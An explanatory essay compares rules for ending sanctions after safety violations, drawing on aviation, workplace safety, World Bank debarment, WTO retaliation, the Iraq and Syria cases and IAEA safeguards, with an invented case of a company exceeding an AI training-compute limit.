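# Whether sanctions for safety violations should lapse once the specific failure is corrected

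## Findings, special measures and the ways they end

When a company or a state breaks a safety rule, the body that enforces the rule can impose a one-time penalty, such as a fine. It can also impose measures that last for months or years, such as extra inspections, a cap on some activity, a suspended licence or a ban. Enforcement bodies differ on when these lasting measures should end. Some lift them once the violator has fixed the fault. Others wait for a period of good conduct, an inquiry that finds nothing else wrong, or a date they set at the start, and a few never lift them.

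The question of whether sanctions should lapse once a failure is corrected arises in nuclear inspection, aviation, workplace safety, public procurement and, lately, artificial intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. If its board of governors finds a state in non-compliance with the state's inspection agreement, it can report this to the United Nations Security Council.

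A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies the term to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

### From a finding to a correction

A finding of non-compliance is a formal decision by a competent body that an actor has broken a rule that binds it. Many faults never lead to such a finding. The enforcement order of the United States aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), lets staff handle many lapses through training, counselling or better procedures, provided the person at fault is willing and able to comply. Staff can also send a warning notice or a letter of correction. None of these counts as a finding of violation. Staff normally refer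 intentional or reckless conduct, and failures to complete a promised correction, to the agency's lawyers for enforcement.

Correction means fixing the failure that the finding names, but whether it includes fixing the cause is disputed. On a narrow reading, an airline that skipped a maintenance check corrects the failure by doing the check. The FAA also requires the corrective action to prevent a recurrence, and when its staff settle a case informally, they must record an analysis of why the lapse happened. A company that never carries out an agreed correction faces enforcement, but if it carries out the correction and finds that it does not work, further correction may be enough.

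Special measures are continuing burdens placed only on violators. Ordinary standards are the rules and level of inspection that apply to actors with no finding against them. A violator that comes off special measures returns to ordinary standards, which may still be strict, since even airlines with clean records get inspected. The finding also stays on file. FAA investigators generally gather five years of a violator's history when they prepare a case, so an old finding can lead to a heavier sanction for a new breach long after the violator has corrected the old one.

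### Fines and special measures

The size of a fine may be contentious, but a fine needs no rule for when it ends, because it is over once the violator pays. For example, California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Either kind of response can follow from the same act. If an airline refuses to let inspectors in, the FAA can seek a civil penalty, which it classes as punitive, or suspend the airline's privileges, which it classes as remedial. The penalty is a fixed sum for a past refusal, while the suspension lasts until the inspection takes place and costs the airline more each day.

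Daily fines are money penalties that work as special measures. A court may order a party to pay a set amount for every day it disobeys an order, so the fine continues until the party complies. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a case about fines for contempt of court, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fine that does not compensate anyone is civil rather than criminal only if the party can purge it by complying. The Court gave daily fines as an example of such a civil fine.

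### Five ending rules

Under *lapse on correction*, special measures end when the violator has corrected the specific failure in the finding. The body in charge verifies the correction and requires nothing further. The FAA's suspension pending inspection is a small example.

*Probation* adds a period of verified good conduct after the correction. The period starts at the correction, not the finding, so a violator that delays the correction also delays its own release. Under its *Severe Violator Enforcement Program (SVEP)*, OSHA, the United States workplace-safety regulator, keeps a public enforcement log of its worst offenders. An employer can leave the log no sooner than three years after OSHA receives acceptable proof that the hazards are gone.

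A *fixed term* ends on a date the body sets in advance, whatever the violator does in the meantime. The World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, bars firms from the contracts it finances when it catches them in fraud or corruption. The World Bank Group's *WBG Sanctioning Guidelines* (2024) include, among other sanctions, debarment for a set period with no conditions for release. Decision-makers may choose it when, for example, the culprits were a few employees who have since left.

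Under *wider clearance*, special measures end only after a finding that nothing is wrong beyond the failure first named. An inspector who has confirmed the repair must still examine the rest of the violator's activities while the violator waits. The IAEA's "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities, is a judgement this broad.

*Permanent measures* include no way to return to ordinary standards. The World Bank Group generally reserves indefinite debarment for severe misconduct where it sees no reasonable prospect of rehabilitation, and expects to use it mostly on individuals, their closely held companies and shell companies. However, the World Bank's *Sanctions System* lists a procedure, issued in March 2024, for releasing certain individuals whom the bank had barred indefinitely under its 1998 and 2001 rules.

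Real regimes combine these ways of ending a sanction. The World Bank Group's default sanction is a three-year debarment with conditional release. The firm must serve the minimum period and also meet conditions, such as disciplining the staff responsible or setting up a programme to prevent fraud. Meeting the conditions early ordinarily does not shorten the three years, and a firm that has not met them by then stays debarred. The bank can also write a sanction that converts into a milder or harsher one, depending on time served or on how the firm performs.

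*Reimposition* means bringing lifted measures back. It can be combined with lapse on correction, probation, a fixed term or wider clearance, but not with permanent measures, which never lift. It can require a new decision or happen automatically when a defined event occurs. The US Commerce Department provided for reimposition by new decision when it lifted its export restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful models in the summer of 2026. In its letter, the department reserved a right to re-evaluate the decision if the company failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed, as reported in Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

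### An invented case: the training run

An invented case illustrates the differences. It concerns a legal limit on the computing used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Several proposed international agreements contain such a limit, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty at the low end of that range. The treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The paper states that it would be better to limit what a model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training it.

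Suppose a country forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and requires developers to report their large runs. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reports the run as 8 × 10²⁴. An auditor notices that the data centre's electricity bills do not match the report. In month 0, the regulator issues a finding of non-compliance that covers both the run and the false report. It fines the company and imposes two special measures: resident inspectors in the company's data centres, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on its new runs, a tenth of what its competitors may use. By month 6, the company has deleted the model and corrected its reporting, and the regulator has verified both.

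The table shows when each rule would remove the inspectors and the cap, assuming a three-year probation and a two-year fixed term. The last two columns change the facts. In one, the company never deletes the model. In the other, it corrects everything by month 6, as before, but a second hidden run that predates the finding is discovered in month 20.

| Ending rule | Correction in month 6 | No correction | Older hidden run surfaces in month 20 |
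|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse on correction | Measures end in month 6 | Measures continue | Measures have already ended; the regulator needs a new finding |
| Probation (three years) | Measures end in month 42, if conduct stays good | Measures continue; the clock never starts | Depends on whether staying silent about the run counts as fresh misconduct |
| Fixed term (two years) | Measures end in month 24 | Measures end in month 24 | Measures end in month 24 |
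| Wider clearance | Measures end once the regulator concludes that nothing else is wrong; no date | Measures continue | Measures continue until the regulator has resolved the second run and completed its inquiry |
| Permanent measures | Measures never end | Measures never end | Measures never end |

Month 6 is the date of correction only on the narrow reading. If correction includes the cause, the regulator also has to confirm that whatever led the managers to falsify a report has been fixed, which could take much longer. Under the fixed term, a company that still has the illegal model in month 24 is no longer under special measures, but the law still applies to it and the regulator can open a new case.

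The rules also affect how likely anyone is to find the second run. If the measures lapse on correction, the resident inspectors leave in month 6, and the run would have to be discovered some other way. If wider clearance is required, the inspectors stay to look for it, and even a company that hid nothing else must accept their presence until the search ends.

Suppose the measures have ended and the company files another false report a year later. With automatic reimposition, the inspectors and the cap return as soon as the defined trigger occurs. Without it, the regulator has to investigate, make a new finding and decide on measures again, and the company trains under the general limit in the meantime.

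### What a measure is for

A regulator choosing among these rules would first ask what the inspectors and the cap are for. A measure can be meant to make the violator correct the failure, to protect others in the meantime, or to punish the violator and deter it and everyone else. Official lists of purposes vary somewhat. United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) lists coercing a target to change its behaviour, constraining it from prohibited activities and signalling that it has violated a norm. Signalling overlaps with punishment but differs slightly, since a body can condemn a breach publicly without doing the violator much harm. The World Bank Group lists protection of its funds, deterrence and rehabilitation.

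If a sanction is meant to induce correction, it naturally lapses once the failure is corrected, because there is nothing left to induce. American law on contempt of court follows this reasoning closely. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tests for Distinguishing Between Civil and Criminal Contempt*, a court that jails someone to make him obey an order may not set a definite term. The prisoner holds the "keys to his own cell" and is released when he complies. The international rule on countermeasures, which one state may take against another to make it stop a breach, follows similar reasoning.

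If the aim is protection, the end of a measure has to depend instead on evidence about the danger. The cap in the invented case protects people only while the company is dangerous, and deleting one model may or may not end that danger. The evidence could be a record of good conduct, which means probation, or a search that finds nothing, which means wider clearance. If a body thinks no evidence could reassure it, the aim of protection supports permanent measures.

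A sanction meant to punish or deter responds to the breach itself, which a later repair does not change, so its natural form is a fine or a fixed term in proportion to the wrong. In criminal contempt, the court may impose a definite sentence or an unconditional fine, and late obedience is not a complete defence. Correction can still shorten a sanction without ending it. Under the World Bank Group's guidelines, the suggested increase in a debarment for severe misconduct, which includes concealment, is one to five years, and the suggested reduction for voluntary corrective action is up to half.

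Most measures serve more than one of these purposes. The Supreme Court observed in *Bagwell* that most contempt sanctions have both punitive and coercive characteristics. Similarly, the cap on the company's training runs gives it a reason to delete the model, keeps it from building another large one, and sets it back against its competitors. If the regulator never said which of these effects it wanted, the company can argue in month 6 that the cap has achieved its purpose, and the regulator can reply that it has barely started to.

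## Sanctions that end when the breach ends

By month 6 of the invented case, the company has deleted its illegal model and corrected its reports, and it wants the cap on its training runs lifted. Its argument is short:

1. The cap exists to bring the company into compliance.
2. The company now complies.
3. So the cap has lost its ground and should end.

The conclusion assumes, though the company would probably not say so, that a continuing burden needs a reason for as long as it continues. Unlike a one-time fine, the cap burdens the company every month, so a good reason for imposing it in month 0 is not enough to justify keeping it in month 7. This assumption is hard to reject. The problem is the word "exists", because the cap may also exist to protect others or to punish.

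### The rule in international law

The strictest legal version of this argument applies to countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break international law but are lawful as a response to another state's breach. In 1978, France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States considered this a breach of the two countries' aviation agreement and prepared to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles. The same agreement entitled France to those flights, so only the French breach could excuse barring them. An arbitral tribunal later upheld the American response.

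Under Article 49 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an injured state may take countermeasures only to induce the other state to meet its obligations, and must as far as possible choose measures that it can later reverse. Article 53 requires it to stop "as soon as the responsible State has complied with its obligations". The Commission, a UN body of jurists, explained in its 2001 commentaries that countermeasures are meant to induce compliance, not to punish, so there are no grounds for continuing them once the other state complies.

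The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a similar rule for trade retaliation. When a member loses a dispute and does not change the offending law in time, the WTO can authorise the winner to raise tariffs on the loser's goods, up to the value of the trade the winner is losing. Under Article 22.8 of the WTO's dispute rules, this retaliation may last only until the loser removes the offending measure, provides another solution to the harm, or reaches a settlement with the winner.

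Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a looser version. It lets member states suspend a violator's rights "until it undertakes the necessary action to conform with its obligations". "Undertakes" could mean that the violator must finish the action or only begin it in earnest, and the difference mattered a good deal for Syria.

These texts help a company under a regulator's cap less than they appear to. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that is excused only until the other side complies. A regulator that caps a company's training runs under a statute is acting lawfully, so it needs no excuse, and the statute can give the cap purposes other than securing compliance. The International Law Commission also limited its rules to measures taken by states and left the Security Council's powers to the UN Charter.

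### What a violator owes besides correction

Even under the law of countermeasures, a state must do more than end its breach. Article 30 requires it to stop and, if circumstances require, to offer assurances and guarantees that the breach will not happen again. Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury. An injured state may therefore keep its countermeasures in place after the breach has ended if the violator refuses to pay for the damage. The International Law Commission argued that otherwise a state could escape countermeasures just by stopping, however serious the breach and whatever damage it had caused.

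The company's second premise is then false in month 6 unless it has also done these other things. How much this delays its release depends on what would satisfy the regulator. Assurances are usually given in words, which a company can do in an afternoon. Guarantees involve something more, such as preventive measures. According to the International Law Commission, injured states usually seek one or the other when a return to the earlier situation does not seem to protect them enough.

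The International Court of Justice accepted a fairly modest guarantee in *LaGrand* (2001). Arizona had failed to tell two German brothers, later executed for murder, that they could contact their consulate. The United States apologised and described a programme to inform police and prosecutors about the duty. The Court held that an apology was not enough in a case of this kind, but that the commitment to carry out the programme met Germany's request for a general assurance. It did not require a trial period to show that the programme worked.

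Under this approach, the company could satisfy the regulator by installing electricity meters that report directly to the auditor. If the regulator wanted two years of accurate readings before lifting the cap, that would be probation, and the regulator could not use the argument from compliance to judge whether two years is reasonable.

Reparation is less of a problem, because an enforcement body can collect a debt without keeping other measures in place. Under WTO law, a member that removes an illegal trade barrier generally owes nothing for the exports other members lost while it was in place. The Security Council demanded reparation from Iraq after the Gulf War, but handled the payments separately from its other demands. Iraq finished paying about $52 billion in compensation in 2022, nearly nineteen years after the Council lifted the trade sanctions.

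### Who has to prove that the breach is over

A violator and the body that sanctioned it will often disagree about whether the violation has been corrected. The WTO faced this in *US – Continued Suspension*. In 1998, its Appellate Body, then the highest WTO tribunal, ruled that the European Communities (EC) could not ban meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, because no proper risk assessment supported the ban. The EC kept the ban, so in 1999 the WTO authorised retaliation against $116.8 million of trade a year by the United States, which put 100% duties on a list of European foods.

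In 2003, the EC adopted a directive that banned one hormone permanently and the other five provisionally. The EC maintained that new scientific studies justified the bans, and it told the WTO that it had complied. The United States disagreed and kept the duties, and the EC brought a case challenging the duties.

Each side thought the other had to act next. The EC argued that the United States had to drop the duties or challenge the new directive, because the law should presume a state acts in good faith and nobody had ruled against the directive. The United States replied that it held a valid authorisation and that nobody had ruled in the directive's favour either.

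The Appellate Body decided in 2008 that an announcement of compliance was not enough to end the retaliation. The authorisation lasted until the EC had removed the illegality in substance. Either side could ask a panel to settle the matter, and both had a duty to ensure that the retaliatory tariffs did not outlast the breach. If the EC brought the case, it would have to describe the new directive clearly and explain how it corrected the faults found in 1998, but it would not have to show that the directive complied with every other WTO rule. The United States would have to establish any new violation it alleged.

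This division of the burden prevents a violator from ending a sanction just by declaring the breach corrected. It also prevents the other side from demanding proof that the violator has committed no other breaches, which would make the sanction's end depend on more than correcting the original one. In the invented case, the company would have to show that it had deleted the model and now reported its runs accurately, while a regulator that suspected a second hidden run would need evidence of one.

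The ruling did not settle whether the EC had complied. A lower panel had found that the new directive still lacked scientific support, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding, partly because two of the panel's experts had helped to write the earlier international evaluations of the same hormones. Under a 2009 deal, Europe opened a quota for beef from untreated cattle and the United States lifted its last duties in 2011, but the ban on hormone-treated beef stayed. A US appeals court had by then ruled that the duties had expired in 2007, because American law ended them after four years unless the industry that benefited asked to continue them, and it had not.

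Outside the WTO, a state that takes countermeasures often has no panel to ask and relies on its own judgement of the facts. If that judgement is wrong, the state has itself broken the law. It therefore has a reason to be careful about continuing the countermeasures that a regulator with broad statutory discretion may not have.

### Punishment after correction

Another objection applies even if the company has fully complied. On a retributive view, the company deserves a burden in proportion to its wrongdoing, and lifting every sanction in month 6 would treat a deliberate lie much like an honest mistake.

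The usual reply is that the regulator can punish the lie with a fine and still lift the cap. The Court of Justice of the European Union separated the two kinds of sanction in a 2005 case against France, which had failed for years to stop its fishermen from landing undersized fish. The Court ordered France to pay a lump sum of €20 million, plus €57.8 million for every further six months that it failed to comply. The lump sum was for the long breach and its effects, so France would owe it even after complying. The six-monthly payments were meant to make France comply, and would stop once it did.

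A larger fine can always replace, as punishment, a cap that outlasts correction. Suppose the false report deserves a $60 million penalty, the regulator has fined the company $36 million, and the cap costs the company $2 million a month. Keeping the cap for a year after correction would make up the missing $24 million. A $60 million fine would impose the same penalty at once and let customers use whatever the company could train in that year. An open-ended cap set without such a calculation is a strange punishment, because its total weight depends on how long the regulator waits rather than on how bad the lie was.

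The reply works only where somebody has the power to impose a large enough fine. California's limit of $1 million per violation would be too small for a serious wrong by a company with billions in revenue. Usually nobody has the power to fine a state, and the International Law Commission concluded that international law does not recognise punitive damages even for the gravest breaches. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, provides for suspending a violator's rights to make it comply but has no fines, so members have to use the suspension to express any condemnation as well. AP (2026) described Syria's loss of its vote simply as a punishment for using toxic gas.

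Where fines are too small or unavailable, the idea that violators deserve punishment can justify keeping a sanction in place for a fixed term after they correct the failure, but it gives no reason to wait for further proof of good behaviour.

### Iraq: the bans that outlasted disarmament

The UN's sanctions on Iraq are the best-known case in which those imposing sanctions disagreed about their purpose. The Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991 after Iraq's defeat, the Council set different conditions for lifting different parts of the ban.

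Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraq's exports, chiefly oil, would have "no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a compensation programme and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Iraq had to give up chemical and biological weapons, missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and anything usable for nuclear weapons. Paragraph 21 set a far vaguer standard for the ban on sales to Iraq, which the Council would review every 60 days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices".

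The export ban was therefore close to a sanction that lapses on correction, but ending it required "Council agreement", which the United States or any of the other four permanent members could veto. The United States held that disarmament would not be enough. Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, announced in May 1991 that all possible sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein was gone. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and insisted that Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with every relevant resolution. That November, President Clinton predicted that the sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". Albright's position fits paragraph 21 reasonably well but is very hard to reconcile with paragraph 22.

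This cannot explain Iraq's early obstruction, whatever its effect on later cooperation. Iraq denied having any biological weapons in its first declaration, in April 1991, before Gates spoke. That summer, it secretly destroyed much of its stockpile without inspectors present and without keeping full records. For the rest of the decade, Iraq could not prove what it had done, which made it harder to get the Council's agreement, even from members who wanted to give it.

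The prospect of release seems to have produced some cooperation from Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded in 2004 that ending the sanctions had been Saddam's main aim since 1991. He had weighed cooperating with inspectors, which might win support for lifting the sanctions, against preserving the knowledge needed to rebuild his weapons. In October 1998, the Council offered Iraq a comprehensive review but did not commit to applying paragraph 22 at the end of it, and the next day Iraq stopped working with the UN inspectors altogether. Iraq had other grievances too, including the inspectors' links with American intelligence, so it is hard to say how much the American statements contributed to its decision.

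Lifting the export ban would not have ended the Council's monitoring of Iraq. Resolution 687 also called for long-term monitoring of Iraqi industry, and the Council approved the plans in Resolution 715 in October 1991, with no end date. Iraq refused to accept them for two years, but by late 1994 a system of cameras and regular visits was largely working. Anyone defending the ban on safety grounds therefore had to argue that monitoring would fail against a government with oil money to spend, as it might well have. The sanctions scholars David Cortright and George Lopez argued in *Containing Iraq* (2004) that the sanctions had worked largely by keeping money and materials out of Saddam's hands. If they are right, the export ban served a protective purpose that paragraph 22 did not mention.

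In December 1999, the Council set new terms in Resolution 1284, which Iraq rejected. The Council would suspend the trade bans for 120 days at a time if Iraq first cooperated fully with a new inspection body for 120 days after a reinforced monitoring system was running. The bans would return automatically five working days after a report that Iraq had stopped cooperating, unless the Council decided otherwise.

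The Council lifted the civilian trade sanctions in May 2003, after the invasion had removed Iraq's government. The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The export ban had therefore continued for more than a decade after Iraq corrected most of the breach, although the Council did not know this at the time. Since late 1996, the Council had allowed Iraq to sell oil to pay for food and medicine. It ended the weapons-related restrictions on the new Iraqi state in December 2010, after Iraq had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted stricter nuclear inspections.

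### Syria: release before correction

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention. In April 2020, OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

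That July, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still held, and resolve every open question about its original declaration. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria completed none of these steps in time.

In April 2021, the full membership of the OPCW suspended Syria's right to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights* reports a vote of 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Many opponents said the organisation had become politicised and questioned the legitimacy of its investigators, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*.

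The members also decided that they would restore Syria's rights once the Director-General had reported that Syria had completed all three measures. The sanction would therefore lapse on correction, and requiring completion removed the ambiguity of "undertakes".

President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The new government opened sites to inspectors, gave them boxes of documents and let them interview former weapons experts. But by May 2026, the OPCW had resolved only 7 of 26 outstanding issues about the original declaration, and the rest involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Inspectors had visited a little over 20 of the more than 100 additional locations that might have been involved in the programme. At one location near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared. The Director-General reported that Syria had still not completed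 any of the three measures.

Under the 2021 rule, then, the suspension should have continued, but the members had already changed the rule. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), they allowed the Executive Council to decide on Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 issues were still open ten days earlier, and does not treat the restoration as an acquittal. Syria still has to complete the three measures, and the investigations of past attacks continue.

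The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall, DW reported. This makes most sense if correcting a breach includes removing its cause. The government that caused the breach by using chemical weapons and lying about them was gone, though the failures named in 2020 remained. For a company that has falsified its reports, the nearest equivalent would be a new board that dismisses the managers responsible and opens the data centres to inspectors before anyone has finished checking the old records.

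There is a good case for what the Council did. The suspension was meant to push a government into cooperating, and by 2026 the government was cooperating. Keeping it would have punished the people who had overthrown the offender. The suspension had never protected anyone from chemical weapons either, because a state can hide sarin whether or not it can vote. Inspections do protect people, and they continue. On the day it restored the vote, the Council also approved arrangements to verify storage and destruction at Syrian sites.

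Such decisions make the conditions that an enforcement body sets in advance for ending sanctions less credible. Iraq faced a list of weapons obligations, but a powerful Council member wanted more than the list required. Council members relaxed Syria's list because they trusted its new government. Both decisions depended on who governed the country, and a future violator could reasonably conclude that the written conditions are only part of what it must satisfy. The clause denying any precedent may limit this somewhat, but other states can still cite the case.

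The early evidence since the change of government favours the more lenient approach. In June 2026, before the Council's vote, Syria amended its declaration to add weapons and sites that Assad had hidden. In August, after the vote, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. Cooperation has thus continued without the suspension, although a few months is a short test and Syria has other reasons to want good relations with the West. Syria also still wants the remaining exceptional measures to end. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reported that in late November 2026 the Syrian delegation asked for a timetable to complete the inspections and destruction so that this could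 happen.

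## What a state must correct under nuclear safeguards

Syria's case left it unclear what counts as correcting a breach, and nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same ambiguity for longer. Suppose a state admits that one of its laboratories secretly separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. "Correcting" this could mean any of the following:

- Repairing the fault: the state declares the plutonium and the laboratory, and inspectors measure both.
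- Removing the cause: the state also dismisses the officials who hid the work, or changes whatever let them hide it.
- Checking the record: inspectors also go through the rest of the nuclear programme to see whether the state hid anything else.

Correcting a specific safeguards failure may take a few weeks, but checking the record of a large nuclear programme can take years. The IAEA's rules are unclear about whether a case ends with the correction or the check, and the agency has closed different cases on different grounds.

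### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each of these states also signs a safeguards agreement, under which it declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and inspectors check the declaration. Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, governs what happens when inspectors find a breach. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, divides the reporting procedure into five steps. The article adds a sixth for states that fail to correct the breach.

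1. Inspectors report the non-compliance to the IAEA's director general.
2. The director general passes the report to the Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred.
4. If it has, the Board calls on the state to "remedy forthwith" the breach.
5. The Board reports the breach to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
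6. If the state does not take "fully corrective action within a reasonable time", the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The IAEA's members can also suspend the rights of a state that persistently violates its agreement.

The Board can take steps 3 to 5 together. Correction makes a formal difference only at step 6, so the Board must report even a breach that the state has already repaired. The wording ("shall report") makes the process automatic in theory, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains. In practice, the Board has considerable discretion, partly because the Statute sets no deadline for step 5. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not send the case to the Security Council until September 2026 (The Express Tribune, 2026).

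The penalties in step 6 have little effect on a state that gets little help from the IAEA. In June 1994, the Board suspended all technical assistance to North Korea except medical aid, and North Korea left the agency three days later. Only the Security Council or individual governments can impose harsher penalties, and they can decide for themselves whether the state has corrected its breach.

The IAEA Statute does not define "fully corrective action" and has no procedure for closing a case. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) reports that American officials asked in 2009 how the IAEA could formally recognise that Iraq was back in compliance. Laura Rockwood, an IAEA legal adviser, replied that the agency had no set process. One possibility was for a member state to write a letter, after which the agency's staff would discuss whether the decision belonged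 to the Board or the director general.

### When the breach is a gap in the evidence

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, provides a second route to a finding. Paragraph 19 lets the Board report a state if inspectors cannot confirm the absence of "diversion", the use of nuclear material for weapons. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces this rule to the negotiators' worry that inspectors would hardly ever be able to prove diversion. Inspectors were unlikely to find a finished bomb, and much more likely to find missing material and inconsistent explanations.

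The Board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Carlson adds that the evidence should make diversion more likely than not, and that uncertainty about whether diversion occurred is not enough. But if a state blocks inspectors from doing their work, he says, the Board can find non-compliance without deciding whether it did.

When inspectors find that they cannot account for a state's plutonium, the state can correct the fault only by helping them account for it. This makes it hard to separate correcting the fault from checking the record. Similarly, if the regulator in the invented case had found that the company withheld its computing records, deleting one model would not have corrected that fault.

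Even a small failure to declare something also leads inspectors to ask about its cause and about the rest of the state's programme. On Carlson's account, they start by presuming that the omission may be part of a plan to divert material, and the state has to satisfy them that it is not. An innocent explanation might be poor training or a misunderstanding of the rules. Inspectors consider how much material was involved, how suitable it was for weapons, and whether the work would fit a plausible route to a bomb.

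### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a state declares ten kilograms of uranium at one site and inspectors weigh it and find ten kilograms, the declaration is correct. But if the state has another two kilograms in a building it never mentioned, the declaration is incomplete, and inspectors won't discover this by weighing the uranium at the first site.

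Safeguards agreements have always covered all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, but before 1991 inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. Iraq, under such an agreement since 1972, built a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The IAEA nearly missed it even after the Gulf War. According to Findlay, the senior inspector David Kay recalled that the report on the first inspection in 1991 would have affirmed that the team had seen "everything, and they, the Iraqis, have nothing". The agency never issued that report, because inspectors found extensive undeclared work during the second inspection.

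The Board responded by confirming that the IAEA could carry out special inspections wherever it had signs of undeclared material or activities. In 1997, it approved the Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that a state can choose to sign. The protocol requires the state to declare more, including work that involves no nuclear material, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. It gives inspectors "complementary access" to many more places, usually at a day's notice. According to Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the aim was to let the IAEA judge whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct.

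The broader conclusion is the IAEA's judgement that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities in a given year. To reach it, the IAEA evaluates everything it knows about a state that has an additional protocol in force, including information from outside sources. It visits further sites where necessary and addresses every anomaly, question and inconsistency. It draws the conclusion if it then has no indication that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities. The state then becomes eligible for a streamlined system that can involve fewer routine inspections.

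Goldschmidt has proposed using the broader conclusion as the end point for a state that has broken the rules. The IAEA does not currently require this. Many states with clean records lack the broader conclusion because they never signed an additional protocol or because the agency is still evaluating them, so requiring it of a violator would demand more than the ordinary standard.

### How four cases went

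| State | Undeclared work | What the state put right | The Board's response | How long the matter stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 100 milligrams of plutonium, separated in 1985 | Declared the work; the old government had already fallen | Finding in 1992, sent to the Security Council for information | Seven weeks from Romania's report |
| Libya | A weapons programme of about 20 years | Gave up equipment and designs; opened sites and records | Finding in 2004, sent to the Security Council for information | Four and a half years from the finding |
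| South Korea | Small enrichment and plutonium experiments, 1979 to 2000 | Declared the work, dismissed staff and created a new oversight body | No finding | Until the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 2007 |
| North Korea | Plutonium beyond the amount it declared in 1992 | Froze some facilities for eight years | Finding in 1993, sent to the Security Council | Still open after 33 years |

The Romanian laboratory that breached safeguards had separated only about 100 milligrams of plutonium, whereas the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The work took place under the communist leader Nicolae Ceauşescu. The government that followed him discovered it, reported it on 29 April 1992 and asked for a special inspection. Inspectors confirmed the account in May. By 17 June, the IAEA's Board was satisfied with the correction, according to a letter from Hans Blix, then the agency's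 director general, reproduced in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992).

Blix mentioned no wider search in that letter. Yet FAS's *Romania Special Weapons* describes a covert weapons programme under Ceauşescu, about which little is publicly known, and dates its end to his overthrow. The Board seems to have relied on the cause of the violation being gone. Seven weeks was too short to check a whole programme, and a government that had just volunteered its predecessor's secret probably seemed unlikely to be hiding others.

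In Libya, by contrast, the ruler responsible for the breach stayed in power. Muammar Gaddafi's government announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its secret weapons programme. It had held private talks with the United States and Britain, which had also intercepted a cargo of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The IAEA Board found Libya in non-compliance the following March but commended it for the steps it was taking. The United States removed the programme's equipment and weapon designs, subject to the agency's own checks.

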